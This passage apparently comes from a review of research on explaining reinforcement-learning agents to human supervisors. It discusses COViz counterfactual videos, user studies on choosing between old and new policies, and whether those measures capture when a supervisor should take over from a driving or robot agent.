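A supervisor can't tell from a clip of a crash whether a different action would have prevented it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* presents COViz, a method that shows the outcomes of both the agent's action and an alternative. At each state, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for seven more steps. The video shows this alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from the real car.

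To build a summary, the program ranks states as DISAGREEMENTS does, by how much the two endings differ in value:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \big|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\big|$$

Here V is the agent's estimate of a state's value, k is the number of steps, and the superscripts p and q mark the path the agent chose and the alternative. Amitai, Septon and Amir, who developed the method, also tried selecting states by the gap between Q-values. That didn't work in this simulator because the agents steered straight back after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost the same.

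COViz could expose the invented agent's mistake at the blocked lane, where its second-best action is to brake, with an estimate of 5.9. If keeping its lane leads to a crash within seven steps, the video will show the crash alongside the alternative, in which the car brakes and drives on. The blocked-lane state would probably also rank high, because even an agent that didn't predict the crash can give a low value to the state after it. The method could miss a crash that happens after more than seven steps.

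But Amitai, Septon and Amir asked people about agents' priorities rather than outcomes. They trained three highway agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and asked which of two rewards each agent prioritised. The first study analysed responses from 115 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each used all three kinds other than the plain summary. The bar charts in the table show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's Q-value.

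| Explanation | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0.31 | Not included |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Bar charts | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bar charts | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either part alone in both studies. The videos and the bar charts didn't differ significantly, and the paper reports no test of the videos against the plain summary. It also doesn't report the score expected from guessing. The example question offers two rewards, which suggests a chance score of 0.50. The outcome videos alone would then be below chance, but the paper describes both the videos and the bar charts as better than random.

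It's not surprising that the videos alone were a poor guide to preferences. A video of what happens after two actions doesn't show which reward made the agent choose one of them. Neither study tested whether the videos would help someone predict a crash or decide when to take over.

People's opinions of the explanations didn't predict how well the explanations worked. In the second study, 57% ranked the videos alone first, and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, the plain summary had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

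### Choosing between an old and a new policy

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat selected clips by their outcomes and also asked people about outcomes. Participants trained an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Each participant watched the agent and corrected its actions. The program then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched the corrections. Participants knew that the new policy could be better or worse than the old one.

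After each of five updates, participants chose whether to keep the new policy. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback, and another saw them on a random board. A third group saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most, which the researchers call *salient contrast*. A control group was told only that the agent had changed, and always received the new policy. The analysis included 280 people, with 62 to 76 in each group.

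The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy was better on average over 18 boards. The salient-contrast group did best by this measure. The difference was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, the salient-contrast group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board. In the control group, 65% of updates improved the average score, so a person who accepted every update would usually be right but would never reject a harmful one.

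The p-values for these choices probably overstate the evidence. For the comparison between salient contrast and the feedback board, the paper reports a Mann-Whitney U of 24,771. With one result per participant, U could be at most 73 × 62 = 4,526, so the test must have treated each person's choices as independent, although choices by the same person are likely to resemble each other. The finding may well hold up in a better analysis, because the gap on harmful updates is large, at 30 percentage points.

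Selecting the board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose a new policy scores ten points more than the old one on one board and one point less on each of the other 17. The new policy is worse on average, but the salient-contrast board is the one where it does better. To find this board, the program also needs the value the user places on every result, which the researchers had because they set the scoring themselves.

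The best clips also depended on the question. When the researchers counted only performance on the feedback board, people who had seen that board did better than the salient-contrast group (p = 0.04). For updates that helped on that board, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group.

At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play a round for a bonus. People in the salient-contrast group delegated to the agent more often than those who had seen random boards (p = 0.02, one-sided), but the differences from the other two groups were not quite significant. Since more delegation isn't necessarily better, the stronger evidence is that in the salient-contrast group, and in no other, the people who delegated had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). However, participants were deciding whether to rely on an agent for a whole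 round, and they couldn't step in once it had begun.

### From judging an agent to taking over

These studies measured different abilities, and a person could be perfect at any of them and still lack something she needs for takeovers.

| Study | What people judged | What a perfect judge might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Menkes and colleagues, pilot | Which agent the summary showed | Whether the agent drives well |
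| Menkes and colleagues, main study | Which of two scenes needed a takeover more | Whether either scene was worth the cost |
| Frost and colleagues, first task | What the agent would do next | Whether a human would do better |
| Frost and colleagues, second task, and Sheidlower and colleagues | Whether an attempt would succeed | When to step in if it went wrong |
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* | Which reward the agent cared about more | Whether the agent was good at earning it |
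| *Assessing Policy Updates* | Which of two policies was better | Where the better policy still fails |

For example, a supervisor may be able to choose the better of two agents from one clip of the other crashing, but that clip doesn't show her when to take the wheel from the agent she chose. A summary that helps with one judgement also may not help with another. Frost and colleagues used the same kinds of videos for both of their tasks and found a benefit in only one.

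Real takeovers also depend on factors that questions about paused scenes don't test. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote robot control supervised simulated robots on three tasks, over about 2,000 runs. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. A stalled robot is easy to notice without preparation, so a summary would help more with failures that lack such a sign, such as a car driving smoothly towards a blocked lane.

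The same study compared the value of the human's action with that of the robot's and found that the human's was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Comparing single actions is a narrow measure, because a correction may help only after several steps. Still, the result suggests that studies can be wrong to count a takeover as correct just because the agent was about to make a mistake, since the human also has to act better than the agent would have.

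*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents (2026)* offers some ways to measure takeovers as they happen when people supervise web agents. One is the number of steps the human takes for each step the agent takes. If the human takes ten of 50 steps, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. Other measures record how far into the task the human steps in and how often the agent resumes work afterwards. These measures describe a person's habits, but you need the rewards to judge whether the takeovers were worthwhile.

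Suppose two supervisors each meet 100 situations with the invented agent, including two blocked lanes. A takeover gains 12 points at a blocked lane and loses 1 anywhere else. The first supervisor catches both blocked lanes but also takes over 20 times needlessly, so she gains 24 − 20 = 4 points. The second catches only one, never takes over needlessly, and gains 12. Yet the first supervisor could easily score higher on a test where they see a blocked lane next to a harmless scene and pick the one that needs a takeover.
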